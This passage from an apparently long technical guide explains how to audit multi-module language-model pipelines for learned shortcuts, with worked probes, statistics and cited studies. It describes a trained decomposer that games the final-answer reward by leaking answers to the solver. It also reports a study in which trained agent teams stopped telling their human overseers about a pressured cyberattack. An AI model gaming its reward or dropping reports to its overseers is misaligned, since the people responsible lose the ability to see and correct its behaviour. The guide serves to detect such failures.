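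This would be a large departure if the designer had specified the original component plan. Yet the new plans look sensible, and the organisations that used them got better at unfamiliar tasks. Zarov and colleagues caution that they haven't established how much the new roles contributed to that improvement.

The results also don't show that a team is the natural way to work, because the training reward included a penalty for hiring fewer specialists than the budget allowed. On the benchmarks where the organisation had an advantage, a single agent recovered about four fifths of it when allowed to write as many tokens as the organisation. The researchers estimate that the single agent took about three times as long, assuming each agent writes at a fixed speed. A developer who only wants accuracy therefore doesn't need most of the division of work, but one with a deadline may want it mainly for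 the speed.

### A test for adaptation

These cases suggest testing whether the gain from training holds with a new partner module, on new data, and within the cost limits the designer intended.

Swapping one weak solver for another would favour the leaking decomposer, since both solvers can copy what it leaks. It could also penalise useful adaptation, because a decomposer may have learned to suit one solver. Zenkner and colleagues note that their decomposer needs retraining whenever the synthesizer changes. Swapping in a stronger solver while leaving the decomposer unchanged is more informative.

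The break-even model shows what to expect, again with made-up numbers. Suppose an untrained decomposer asks two sub-questions, and the weak solver gets each right half the time. After training, one decomposer asks three simpler sub-questions, each of which the weak solver gets right 80% of the time, and another writes the answer itself. The stronger solver gets 90% of the original sub-questions right and 95% of the simpler ones.

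| Decomposer | With the weak solver | With the stronger solver |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.9 × 0.5² = 0.23 | 0.9 × 0.9² = 0.73 |
| Writes simpler sub-questions | 0.9 × 0.8³ = 0.46 | 0.9 × 0.95³ = 0.77 |
| Writes the answer | 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 | 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 |

Having the decomposer write the answer looks like the best strategy with the weak solver, but is worse than no training with the stronger one. The decomposer that writes simpler sub-questions keeps a small lead with the stronger solver, and its pipeline improves a great deal.

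That lead could disappear without any shortcut. If the stronger solver also got 95% of the original sub-questions right, the untrained decomposer would reach 0.81, because two steps leave less room for error than three. The simpler sub-questions would then be unnecessary, but the solver would still be answering sub-questions correctly. The developer should therefore check mainly whether a better solver raises the pipeline's accuracy, and only then consider the lead over the untrained version.

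Testing on new data exposed the degenerate subgoals in Zenkner and colleagues' experiment, and changing the passages exposed the reader that had stopped following them. These tests might miss the problem in Cao and colleagues' decomposer, which took its answers from the passages and would probably have given the new answer if the passages had changed. A harder check is to give the decomposer questions it can't answer alone. Writing the answer won't help on those questions, but simpler sub-questions still can if the difficulty lies in the separate steps.

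To check the cost limit, the developer should compare the pipeline with the strong module alone, on the same budget of money or time. In the example, the leaking decomposer could answer correctly 60% of the time alone, so the solver adds expense and a few copying errors. If the budget allows the large model to read every document, the developer should remove the solver. If the large model was meant to see only the question while cheap solvers did the reading, the developer should run the test that way. A decomposer without the passages has much less to leak and may still write good sub-questions. Asking three sub-questions instead of two increases solver calls by 50%, which also has to fit the limit.

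A pipeline could pass all three parts and still be hard to oversee, because each part measures only accuracy. Zarov and colleagues put their organisations in simulated situations that called for a report to a human. In one, other agents pressed the team to join a cyberattack. The team's agents refused throughout training, but the share of runs in which one of them told the humans in charge fell from 77% to zero. The researchers suspect this happened because training didn't reward such reports, though they didn't test that explanation.

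## How can you tell whether a module still does its job?

The final score doesn't show what each module contributed, so a developer has to test the modules directly. A probe is a test that changes or removes a module's input or output to see what the module's behaviour depends on. There are six useful kinds, and each can miss a shortcut that another would catch.

### Correct answers from modules that don't do their jobs

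Researchers found this problem in modular systems before language-model pipelines became common. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) studied neural module networks, which turn a question into a small program and run each step in a separate module. Suppose the network has to decide whether "All the dogs are black" is true of two images. The "find" module should pick out every dog, "filter" should keep the black ones, and "count" should count both groups so that the program can compare the totals.

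Training for the basic version of the network rewarded only a correct final answer. In one example, this version correctly answered "false" even though its "find" module had missed a dog, because "find" had taken over part of the filtering.

Annotators marked the objects that each module should have selected in 536 examples. The last column below compares the modules' selections with the annotators', using an F1 score where 1 is a perfect match. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the modules could choose only from objects that a separate detector had proposed.

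| Version | Accuracy | Match with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Model without modules | 71.7% | not applicable |
| Modules, with a flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Modules, with a counter that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Modules, best match | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The flexible counter had access to the image features, so it could learn to do some of the finding and filtering itself. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen that version.

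A poor match can also have causes other than a shortcut. The "find" module scored 0.71 on dogs but only 0.05 on safety pins, probably because safety pins were rare in the data. A better match also didn't always help with new kinds of question. On image tasks, the version with the worst match tended to generalise best. On text questions, extra training for individual modules improved the match and raised the score on unfamiliar question types from 32.3 to 78.3.

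This method needs a known correct output for every module. That's possible for a module that finds dogs in a picture, but a good sub-question or caption can take many forms, so language-model pipelines usually need less direct tests.

### Carrying information and using it

A message can also carry information that nobody uses, as Lowe, Foerster and colleagues showed in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019). They trained pairs of agents on a game whose payoffs change every round. Each agent could send the other a symbol before choosing an action.

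An agent's symbols helped to predict its next actions, but this didn't show that the agents were communicating, because it also happened when the researchers replaced every symbol with a random one before delivery. In the smallest game, the mutual information between an agent's symbol and its next action, which measures how much one reveals about the other, was 0.20 in both cases. Each agent used the same hidden layers to choose its symbol and its action, so the symbol reflected the action by accident. With separate networks for the two choices, the mutual information fell to 0.03.

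Lowe and colleagues call it positive signalling when a message depends on what its sender saw or will do, and positive listening when a message changes the receiver's behaviour. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a relatively weak demand. A single message with a slight effect is enough to meet it, so measuring the size of the effect is more useful.

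To do that, keep the receiver's other inputs fixed, give it different messages and record how its choices change:

influence = Σₘ p(m) Σₐ p(a | m) ln[p(a | m) / p(a)].

Here p(m) is the probability of message m, p(a | m) is the probability that the receiver chooses action a after receiving m, and p(a) is the average of p(a | m) over all messages. Suppose two passages are equally likely, and a reader answers yes 90% of the time with one and 10% with the other. The influence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.37, and the maximum is 0.69. If the passage makes no difference to the answer, the influence is 0.

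It's important to calculate this separately for each question, because a useful passage leads to the answer yes on some questions and no on others, and averaging across questions can hide its effect. Using this kind of test, Lowe and colleagues found that changing the symbol had almost no effect on the receiver in 89% of rounds in the smallest game and 99.9% in the largest.

In a retrieval pipeline, signalling without listening happens when the retriever supplies a good passage and the reader ignores it. A leaking decomposer passes the tests for both signalling and listening, because its message carries information and the solver uses it. To catch leakage, the developer also has to check what that information is.

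Some pipelines don't need a separate test of whether one module uses another's messages. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that when a game can't be won without a shared code, success already proves communication. Likewise, when a captioning pipeline's questions can't be answered without the image, success proves that the answering module uses the captions.

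### Swap the input for one with a different answer

You can test a reader with questions whose answers depend on one fact in the passages. You change that fact and check that no other passage still states the original fact. You then ask a model from outside the pipeline to answer from the altered passages, and discard any question where it doesn't give the new answer.

It helps to count new answers, original answers, other answers and refusals separately. If the reader often gives the original answer after the edit, it is probably not using the passage. Many refusals suggest a different problem, such as the reader detecting the edit.

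On yes/no questions, a reader that guesses at random will seem to follow half of the altered passages. A stricter score counts a question only if the reader answers correctly with both the original passage and the altered one. Random guessing then scores 25%, and a reader that gives the same answer regardless of the passage scores 0.

Swapping a fact can make a passage implausible. If a reader has learned that Mount Diablo is in California, it may be reasonable for it to reject a passage that puts the mountain in Nevada. Cao and colleagues instructed their reader not to use outside knowledge that conflicted with the passages, so in their test it should have answered from the altered text. Without such an instruction, it would be hard to say which answer was right. Obscure or fictional subjects avoid this problem because the reader has learned nothing about them, but they also make the test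 easier, so the developer should include some familiar facts too. A second edit that changes the wording but not the answer can show whether the reader is responding to the changed fact or just to unusual text.

When testing a decomposer, its sub-questions matter more than the final answer, because a leak might not change the pipeline's accuracy. If the altered passages place Mount Everest in Bhutan, a decomposer that doesn't leak should ask the same sub-questions as before. A leaking one would switch from "What is the population of Nepal?" to "What is the population of Bhutan?". Sampling also changes the wording from run to run, so the developer should compare only names, dates and other facts, and check how often those change without a swap.

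### Use an irrelevant input, or none

If a reader is often right when given an unrelated passage, it must be using memory or guessing. As in the swap test, the developer should count refusals separately. An accuracy of 0.19 on yes/no questions could mean that the reader answered 19% of them and was always right, or that it guessed on 38%, got half of those right, and refused the rest.

A random passage is also easy to recognise as useless. A reader may decline to answer when it gets an unrelated article about football, but answer from memory when the passage is on the right topic and lacks the answer. Real retrievers more often return on-topic passages that lack the answer, so the test should include them.

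Removing the input is the simplest test, but the results are easy to misread. If the module does as well without the input, it probably doesn't need it. If it does worse, it may have been using the input, or it may be failing because the prompt is unlike anything in its training. Lowe and colleagues warn that a network can fail when a message disappears even if the message contained nothing useful. They recommend training separate versions with and without the channel, which is more reliable but takes much more compute.

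Removal can also miss a leak completely, as it did in Cao and colleagues' decomposer pipeline. A decomposer that leaks the answer needs the passages to find it, and so does the solver in a pipeline without a leak, so accuracy collapses in both cases when the passages are removed.

Removing the passages from the solver alone would be more informative. If the decomposer isn't putting answers in its sub-questions, a small solver without passages should rarely be right. If the solver still gets most answers right, they must have come from the sub-questions or from what it has memorized. Running the same test on the untrained pipeline shows how much the solver has memorized.

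### Search the messages for the answer

You can look for answer leakage by searching each message for the correct final answer, the correct answers to the intermediate steps, and common variants such as "USA" and "United States". The search should ignore names that already appear in the question. Results should be separate for final and intermediate answers, and should count questions with at least one leak rather than sub-questions, so that a repeated name counts only once.

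A text search for the correct answer misses paraphrases. For example, "What is the population of the country whose capital is Kathmandu?" identifies Nepal without naming it. The search also misses wrong answers, so a decomposer that answers every question itself and is right 60% of the time would appear to leak on only 60% of questions.

Other matches are harmless. An answer such as "two" can occur in almost any message, and even a good caption can contain the answer, as in the clock example. To see how common both kinds of error are, the developer can read a random sample of messages. Suppose the search finds 80% of real leaks and wrongly flags 5% of honest messages. If t is the true share of leaks and the search flags 60% of messages, then

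0.60 = 0.80t + 0.05(1 − t),

which gives t = 0.73. These error rates may change during training as the wording changes, so the developer should read a new sample from time to time.

The solver may not use an answer that appears in a message. You can check by masking the answer and running the solver again. If a sub-question contains "Nepal" where it should have "#1", putting "#1" back makes the solver use its own answer to the first step. If the decomposer never asked the first step, you can replace the name with a blank.

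Masking can also lower accuracy just by making a sentence harder to read. Masking an unrelated phrase of similar length in the same messages controls for this. If masking the answer lowers accuracy much more, the solver was relying on the answer.

### Replace the partner

The stronger-solver test described earlier can also probe whether the decomposer still does its job. You give the same stronger solver to both the trained and the untrained pipeline, leave the decomposers unchanged, and compare the gains. The new solver also has to understand the format, which you can check first by seeing whether it can answer good sub-questions written by a person.

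The gain from the stronger solver may also shrink for reasons other than a shortcut. If the trained pipeline is already right 95% of the time, a stronger solver can raise accuracy by at most five percentage points. If the decomposer now asks very simple sub-questions, even the weak solver may answer nearly all of them. The developer therefore has to read some messages before treating a small gain as evidence of a shortcut.

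A version that takes less work is to pair the trained decomposer with the untrained solver, and the untrained decomposer with the trained solver. If the trained decomposer alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement, the solver has probably learned little. The decomposer may have learned to ask better questions or to leak answers, and this test can't distinguish between the two.

If accuracy collapses when you replace one module with an equally capable one, the original two may have developed a private code, they may have adapted to each other in a useful way, or the new module may use a different format.

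### Block attention to a message

The sixth probe tests attention inside the receiving model. A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens as it predicts the next one. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a sentence by blocking attention to it at every layer. In their study of lazy agents, Zhang and colleagues adapted this method to messages between agents.

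For a pipeline, the procedure is:

1. Run the receiver normally and save its output, along with its probabilities for each next token.
2. Feed it the same output again, but block attention to the message.
3. Compare the two sets of probabilities at each token, and average the differences.

The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the probability of each token with the message and q is its probability without it. Suppose a reader outputs "yes" with probability 0.9 when it can attend to the passage. If blocking the passage lowers this to 0.5, the divergence is 0.37. If blocking it lowers the probability only to 0.85, the divergence is 0.01, so the passage had little effect.

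Bogdan and colleagues note that the method assumes blocking attention doesn't itself cause strange behaviour. To check their results, they had the model write 100 continuations from just after a sentence and 100 from just before it. They then compared the first set with the continuations in the second set where the model replaced the sentence with one that had a different meaning.

The two methods agreed only modestly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Perfect agreement was unlikely, because resampling also captures indirect effects through later sentences and has random noise. But the test covered just 20 solutions by one model to ten maths problems, so there is little evidence that attention blocking gives accurate values for messages between modules.

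Resampling doesn't require access to a model's internals, but generating 100 continuations per message takes a lot of compute. During training, Zhang and colleagues used a method that needs less compute. They deleted a message and measured how much the probability of the receiver's actual reply changed. To reduce noise, they averaged the result over messages with nearly the same meaning.

The value can be low even when the receiver uses the information, because the same information may also appear elsewhere in its input. It can also be high when the sender isn't doing its job, since a solver that copies a leaked answer depends heavily on the message. Blocking attention to the solver's passages as well helps detect copying. If the solver used to rely on the passages and now relies almost entirely on the sub-question, it is probably copying.

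### When to test, and on how many questions

The developer should run every probe before training, since an untrained module may already ignore its role. Cao and colleagues also compared prompts at this stage, and their untrained reader followed 65.9% of swapped passages with the role instructions and 58.0% with a plainer prompt. If the instructions make no difference, the developer should rewrite them before training, because training would have no role-specific behaviour to preserve.

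Probes that take very little compute, such as a text search, should run at every checkpoint, with the same questions and sampling settings each time. Testing only at the start and end wouldn't show when a sudden jump like the one in Cao and colleagues' experiment happened. Partner swaps and resampling can wait until the text search finds something.

Testing each module on its own isn't enough. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a retrieval system whose F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.59 over 11 days while every component passed its health checks. A change to the search index caused the drop, not a learned shortcut, but tests of separate modules can miss shortcuts in the same way.

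Small test sets make many changes hard to interpret. If accuracy is p on n questions, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At an accuracy of 0.55 on 200 questions, that is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 200) = 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 62%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many questions.

Comparing two checkpoints on the same questions is more precise than comparing them on different ones. Suppose 20 of 200 answers change from right to wrong and 10 change from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 5 points, with a standard error of about 2.7 points. If each checkpoint had answered a different set of 200 questions, the standard error would be about 5 points.

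These calculations treat each question as one observation because its sub-questions aren't independent tests, since leaking can affect all of them at once. The standard error leaves out differences between training runs, and measuring those requires more runs.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If the tests are independent and each of ten checkpoints has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. When a probe crosses the limit, the developer should repeat it on new questions before changing anything.

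### A worked audit

Suppose a company builds a pipeline to answer questions about its staff handbook. A large decomposer and a small solver both receive the relevant passages. The decomposer should split "How much notice must the manager of the Leeds office give?" into "What grade is the manager of the Leeds office?" and "How much notice must someone on #1 give?", where #1 is the answer to the first question.

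The company sets aside 400 test questions. Before training, it decides to investigate any rise of more than 10 percentage points in the share of questions whose sub-questions contain the correct final answer. A simple search at this stage flags 17% of the questions, but the figure falls to 5% after the company excludes words that already appear in the original question. These numbers are all made up.

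| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy with swapped passages | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Questions where the swap changed a fact in the sub-questions | 8% | 71% |
| Accuracy with irrelevant passages | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Accuracy with no passages for either module | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy with no passages for the solver only | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Questions with the correct final answer in the sub-questions | 5% | 46% |
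| Accuracy with a stronger solver | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Effect of blocking the solver's attention to the passages (KL divergence) | 1.8 | 0.4 |

Three of these tests would not have revealed the problem. The trained pipeline gives the new answer when the passages change, and it is nearly always wrong when it gets irrelevant passages or none. A pipeline whose modules all do their jobs would produce these results, but so would one whose decomposer reads the answers in the passages and passes them on.

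The other results point to leakage. After training, the solver gets 45% of questions right without seeing the handbook, up from 7% before. The stronger solver raises accuracy by 30 points before training but by only 9 afterwards. This 21-point difference is more than four times its standard error, which is at most 5 points.

Next, the company checks whether the solver uses the leaked answers. The search finds 184 questions whose sub-questions contain the correct final answer, and the solver gets 175 of these right. It gets 57 right after the company masks the answers, but 164 right when the company masks an unrelated phrase instead.

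The search doesn't count wrong answers, so a staff member reads the sub-questions for 50 randomly chosen questions. In 35 of them, the decomposer has stated a final answer, right or wrong, as in the sub-question "Does a grade 7 manager have to give 12 weeks' notice?" The decomposer therefore answers an estimated 70% of questions itself, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 83%.

The company also checks whether the solver has improved. The trained solver reaches an accuracy of 0.31 with the untrained decomposer, almost the same as before training, while the untrained solver reaches 0.52 with the trained decomposer. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from the decomposer.

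Some of that gain may still have come from the decomposer learning to ask slightly better questions. The share of questions with a leaked answer stayed between 5% and 9% for the first four epochs, then jumped to 33% in the fifth. By the end of the fourth, accuracy had already risen from 0.30 to 0.37, and the extra leaks could explain at most about 4 of those 7 percentage points.

The masking test probably overstates how much of the total gain came from leaks. Masking lowers the pipeline's overall accuracy to about 0.26, below its level before training. But masking leaves only a sentence with a blank in it, whereas a decomposer that didn't leak answers would have written a proper sub-question.

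The company concludes that the decomposer no longer does its job on most questions and that the solver mainly copies the decomposer's answers. To find out whether the solver's weakness caused this, the company would have to retrain the pipeline with the stronger solver.

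## How do you find the module that limits the system?

The company in the audit knows that its decomposer answers most questions itself, but it doesn't know which module to improve. The bottleneck is the module whose improvement would raise the pipeline's accuracy most, which isn't always the one that makes the most mistakes. A captioner might misread a third of all diagrams, but if the reasoner fails on most problems even with a perfect caption, better captions won't help much.

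A developer can look for the bottleneck by feeding correct outputs into the pipeline or by swapping in stronger and weaker models. Both methods work well while the modules perform their intended tasks, but they can identify the wrong module once any module has learned a shortcut.

### Replacing one module's output with a correct one

Oracle substitution means replacing one module's output with a correct one to see how much the whole pipeline improves. For a decomposer and a solver, the procedure is:

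1. Run the pipeline on a set of test questions, save every message and record the accuracy.
2. Have a person write good sub-questions for each test question, following the decomposer's instructions and seeing only what the decomposer sees.
3. Give these sub-questions to the solver and record the accuracy again.
4. Go back to the decomposer's own sub-questions and have a person answer them, seeing only what the solver sees. Record the accuracy.
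5. Compare the two gains.

In the first example of the break-even model, the decomposer writes good sub-questions 90% of the time and the solver gets each of two steps right half the time, so the pipeline scores 0.9 × 0.5² = 0.225. A perfect decomposer would raise the score only to 0.25, while a perfect solver would raise it to 0.9, so the solver is the bottleneck.

The limits on what each person sees matter because someone who answers sub-questions with the original question in view could make up for a bad decomposition. The solver's apparent gain would then include repairs to the decomposer's work. Likewise, someone writing the sub-questions who asks "What is the population of Nepal?" has already done part of the solver's job.

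Replacing the solver's final answer would also be pointless, because accuracy would rise to 100% whatever the decomposer did. The person has to answer the sub-questions as written, so that bad ones still lead to wrong final answers.

These gains are upper bounds, since no real solver gets every step right. A correct output also may not suit the next module, as with some of the reference subgoals in Zenkner and colleagues' experiment.

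### The weakest link in a person detector

Computer vision researchers used this approach long before language-model pipelines existed. *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors* (Parikh and Zitnick, 2011) studied software that finds people in photographs in four stages. The software extracts simple features such as edges, detects body parts, checks whether the parts are arranged like a person, and removes duplicate detections.

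They paid online workers to take over different stages. To replace the part detector, workers looked at small image patches in random order and decided whether each showed a head, a torso, a leg or something else. The workers couldn't see the rest of the photograph, so they had no more context than the software.

The score was average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed people and false detections. The software alone scored 0.71 on 50 fairly easy images and 0.46 on 100 harder ones. On the harder images, having humans detect the parts raised the score by up to 0.24, the largest gain, so part detection limited the system most. Human judgement about context and duplicates raised the score by up to 0.15, and human judgement about the arrangement of parts made no consistent difference.

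A correct output can cause the next module to fail. In one of the failures, the workers labelled body parts almost perfectly, but the software that checked the parts' arrangement made mistakes because the researchers hadn't asked the workers to distinguish left limbs from right ones.

The division into stages may itself have limited the system. Workers who saw whole photographs, in colour or grey, did better than any mixture of human and software stages. You can't detect such a limit by replacing single modules, which is another reason to compare the pipeline with one strong model working alone.

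Parikh and Zitnick acknowledge that their analysis leaves out dependencies between the stages. For example, the arrangement of parts might matter more when part detection is poor, and developers can train the two stages together. In *Analyzing Semantic Segmentation Using Hybrid Human-Machine CRFs* (2013), Mottaghi, Fidler and colleagues later used people in place of each component of a model that labels image regions.

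In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) had human workers simulate fixes to the components of an image captioner, and measured how much each fix should improve the whole system. They point out that errors can be amplified or suppressed as they pass from one component to the next, which makes it hard to tell which component caused a failure.

Fixing a module can make the whole system worse, for example when a later module has learned to suppress its errors. If a captioner's first module reports far too many dogs, its second module may learn to ignore most of them. If a developer then fixes only the first module, the second will keep ignoring dogs that are really there.

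### Running every pairing

People are slow and expensive, and a developer can't buy a perfect module. A swap grid uses real models instead. The developer chooses a weak and a strong model for each role, then runs every pairing on the same questions without training the modules together. These numbers are made up:

| | Weak solver | Strong solver | Gain from the stronger solver |
|---|---|---|---|
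| Weak decomposer | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Strong decomposer | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Gain from the stronger decomposer | 0.05 | 0.25 | |

The solver is the bottleneck, because upgrading it helps more than upgrading the decomposer, whether the other module is weak or strong. When the other module is weak, upgrading the solver adds 0.25 and upgrading the decomposer adds 0.05. When the other module is strong, the gains are 0.45 and 0.25.

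On average, upgrading the solver adds 0.35 and upgrading the decomposer adds 0.15, which together account for the whole improvement from 0.20 to 0.70. These averages are the modules' Shapley values, a measure from game theory that credits each member with its average contribution over every order in which the members could join.

The interaction measures how much the value of one upgrade depends on the other:

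0.70 − 0.25 − 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.20.

If the two gains added up, the strong pair would score 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.50. It scores 0.70 because good sub-questions help more when the solver can answer them. A developer who started from two weak models and upgraded only the decomposer would gain 0.05 and think the upgrade almost useless, though the same upgrade adds 0.25 once the solver is strong.

The two mixed pairings are enough to rank the two upgrades, because the difference between their scores (0.45 − 0.25) always equals the difference between the upgrades' average gains (0.35 − 0.15). With 400 questions per pairing, the standard error of that difference is about 0.03, and usually less if both pairings use the same questions. Estimating the interaction requires all four pairings and has a standard error of about 0.045.

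The upgrades also need to be comparable, since a large upgrade to one module may help more than a small upgrade to another just because it is larger. The simplest way to ensure this is to use the same two models in both roles. A retriever and a reader can't swap models like this, so for them the developer might compare upgrades that cost the same.

The number of combinations doubles with each extra module, so testing them all takes 32 runs for five modules. You can use fewer runs by upgrading each module alone in a system where every module is weak, then downgrading each module alone in a system where every module is strong. For five modules, this takes 12 runs, including one for each starting system. If a module's value differs greatly between the two systems, that value depends on the other modules.

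### How joint training hides the bottleneck

Now suppose the developer trains the strong decomposer and the weak solver together on the final answer, and the decomposer learns to leak. As in the audit, a stronger solver then adds little:

| Strong decomposer | Weak solver | Strong solver | Gain from the stronger solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| After joint training, leaking answers | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.02 |

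Replacing the weak solver now gains only eight correct answers on 400 questions, so the solver looks adequate and the developer may decide to spend the money elsewhere. The same upgrade would raise the pipeline's accuracy to 0.70 if the decomposer left the solving to the solver.

The second row correctly describes the trained pipeline, where the decomposer's ability limits accuracy because the decomposer answers the questions. It does not show that the decomposer also limits the design. A developer who switches to a bigger decomposer on this evidence will mainly make leaking work better.

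Oracle substitution fails in the same way. If a person answers the leaked sub-questions, accuracy barely rises, because many of those sub-questions already contain a wrong answer. If a person replaces them with good sub-questions, the weak solver has to answer them itself, and accuracy might fall from 0.55 to 0.28. When a correct output makes a pipeline worse, the developer should check for a shortcut as well as a format mismatch.

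The developer should therefore run the grid before joint training, or use messages known to stay within the decomposer's role. Sub-questions written by a person are the safest choice. Sub-questions from an untrained decomposer take less work to produce, but they need checking because they may already contain some answers.

Using the trained decomposer and keeping only the questions where it didn't leak can make a weak solver look adequate again. If the decomposer leaks mainly where the solver fails, the remaining questions will be the ones the solver can handle.

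A grid run before joint training can also underestimate a module that would have improved with training. To allow for this, the developer can first train each candidate solver separately on sub-questions with known answers. This shows what the solver can learn when no other module does its part of the task.

### Planners and executors

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores that form real swap grids, although its main purpose is to test how easily attackers can mislead agents. In the benchmark, a planner turns a request, such as changing a rent payment, into steps. An executor carries them out with software tools, and the planner can check the results and revise the plan.

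They ran each pairing five times on 84 tasks involving banking, travel, workplace chat and office work. They only prompted the models and didn't train them together, so the scores are free of shortcuts learned in joint training. Two of the grids use a clearly weaker and a clearly stronger model:

| Models (stronger, weaker) | Both weak | Strong planner only | Strong executor only | Both strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
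| GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano | 57.7% | 71.8% | 48.7% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.6% | 40.8% | 33.8% | 64.4% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that a weak planner does more damage than a weak executor, and that a stronger executor can't make up for it. Their results with GPT models strongly support this. Upgrading the planner adds 17.8 points and upgrading the executor subtracts 5.3, each averaged over both options for the other module.

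The evidence from the Gemini models is weaker. Upgrading the planner adds 20.9 points and upgrading the executor adds 13.9, a difference of 7 points. Dong and colleagues give a margin for each score but call it a standard error in one place and a standard deviation in another. If it is a standard error, the 7-point difference has a standard error of 5.4 and could be chance. The 19.3-point interaction between the upgrades is more convincing because it is about 2.5 times its standard error even on that reading. Each Gemini upgrade therefore added much more when the other module was also strong.

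The GPT grid also includes a case where a better module made the system worse. With GPT-5-nano as the planner, replacing the GPT-5-nano executor with GPT-5-mini lowered the score from 57.7% to 48.7%. Perhaps the better executor followed bad plans more faithfully, but the scores alone can't confirm that.

The planner isn't the bottleneck in every model family. With DeepSeek's R1 and V3, all four planner-executor pairings scored between 75% and 79%, so neither role stood out. For the Claude models, the results don't cover every pairing, but the executor seems to matter more. Upgrading the executor from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 added 5.6 points with a Sonnet 4 planner, while the same upgrade to the planner added 1.9 points with a Sonnet 3.7 executor.

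The way *PEAR* divides the roles may also make the planner more important. The planner's prompt asks for a complete, executable plan and lets it inspect the accounts, messages or files involved, so it does much of the reasoning before the executor starts. In Cao and colleagues' pipeline, the solver is supposed to find the facts itself. *PEAR*'s results therefore don't imply that a decomposer is usually the bottleneck.

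A module can also limit the system because it lacks information. In another experiment, Dong and colleagues paired a GPT-5-mini planner with a GPT-5-nano executor and gave the planner a record of earlier steps in the same task. The score rose from 65.6% to 81.0%. Giving the executor a record as well raised the score only to 81.6%. A developer should therefore check what information a module receives before paying for a larger model.

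### Finding unstable modules

Other methods try to find the faulty module from records of what each module did, without running every combination. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) distorts the pipeline's input and checks which modules change their output when they shouldn't. For example, adding fog to a photograph of a railway shouldn't change the speed limit a module reads from a sign.

They write a rule for each module, and a run counts as failed if any module breaks its rule. A module's failure score is

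F = failed runs in which the module broke its rule / all failed runs.

Each module's share of the blame is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. If the detector breaks its rule in 30 of 40 failed runs and the sign reader breaks its rule in 20, their scores are 0.75 and 0.5. The detector gets 60% of the blame and the sign reader gets 40%. The full procedure also adds to a module's score when the distortion changes whether the module runs.

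This method finds unstable modules, which may not be the ones that limit accuracy. A solver that always gives the same wrong answer never breaks its rule. A change counts as a failure even if it doesn't affect the final output. If an error in one module changes the output of the next, the method records a failure for both. Chowdhury and D'Souza describe the scores as correlations that don't establish which module caused a failure.

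*SETA* was tested on a railway vision system in which an object detector can call five classifiers, though only two of them ran during the experiments. The detector had the highest blame score under all ten distortions in the published results, but there were no known faults to compare the scores with. The formula also requires the blame shares to add up to 1, but the published shares add up to between 0.10 and 1.05, depending on the distortion.

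The test that came closest to checking the method's accuracy used three image classifiers working side by side. *SETA* estimated each one's accuracy to within two percentage points, but ranked a small custom network last when a model called VGG16 was actually the least accurate. It estimated their accuracies at 81.3% and 81.7%, while the actual figures were 80.0% and 79.8%. The mistake is tiny, but these classifiers don't pass messages to one another, so the test couldn't show whether the method can trace a fault through a pipeline. A third test, on software that reads text in images, checked whether the output stayed stable but didn't check whether the method blamed the right module.

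### Does the blame lie upstream?

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, analyze logs of failed runs. They argue that existing tools tend to attribute a failure to the agent where it becomes visible rather than to its cause earlier in the run. In their example, a final agent reports that a web search found nothing because an earlier agent had written a far too narrow query.

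Their method follows the messages back from the failure and gives each agent a score:

B = φ × (Y′ − Y).

Here φ is the agent's Shapley value, Y is the actual outcome and Y′ is the predicted outcome if the agent had worked normally. The score also uses a threshold for what counts as success. The method resembles oracle substitution, but it simulates the correct behaviour, so the result depends on how good the simulation is. It assumes that influence between agents doesn't run in a circle, which makes it less suitable for agents that revise each other's work.

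Ma and colleagues tested the method on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs in which people had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Some of the agent teams were designed by hand and others by an algorithm. The table shows how often each method chose correctly.

| Method | Agent, algorithm-designed teams | Agent, hand-designed teams | Step, algorithm-designed teams | Step, hand-designed teams |
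|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o reads the whole log | 54.3% | 55.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o checks one step at a time | 35.2% | 34.5% | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Ma and colleagues' method | 48.5% | 56.8% | 36.2% | 18.2% |

The method was better at finding the step but not clearly better at finding the agent. Ma and colleagues write that it beat every alternative on every measure, but GPT-4o named the right agent more often in the algorithm-designed teams. They also tested on only a tenth of the runs, about 18, so the method's 1.6-point lead on the hand-designed teams amounts to less than one run.

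On a second benchmark, TRAIL, the method found the right step in 44.6% of failures on information-gathering tasks and 14.3% on software tasks. The averages for the alternatives were 24.8% and 10.5%.

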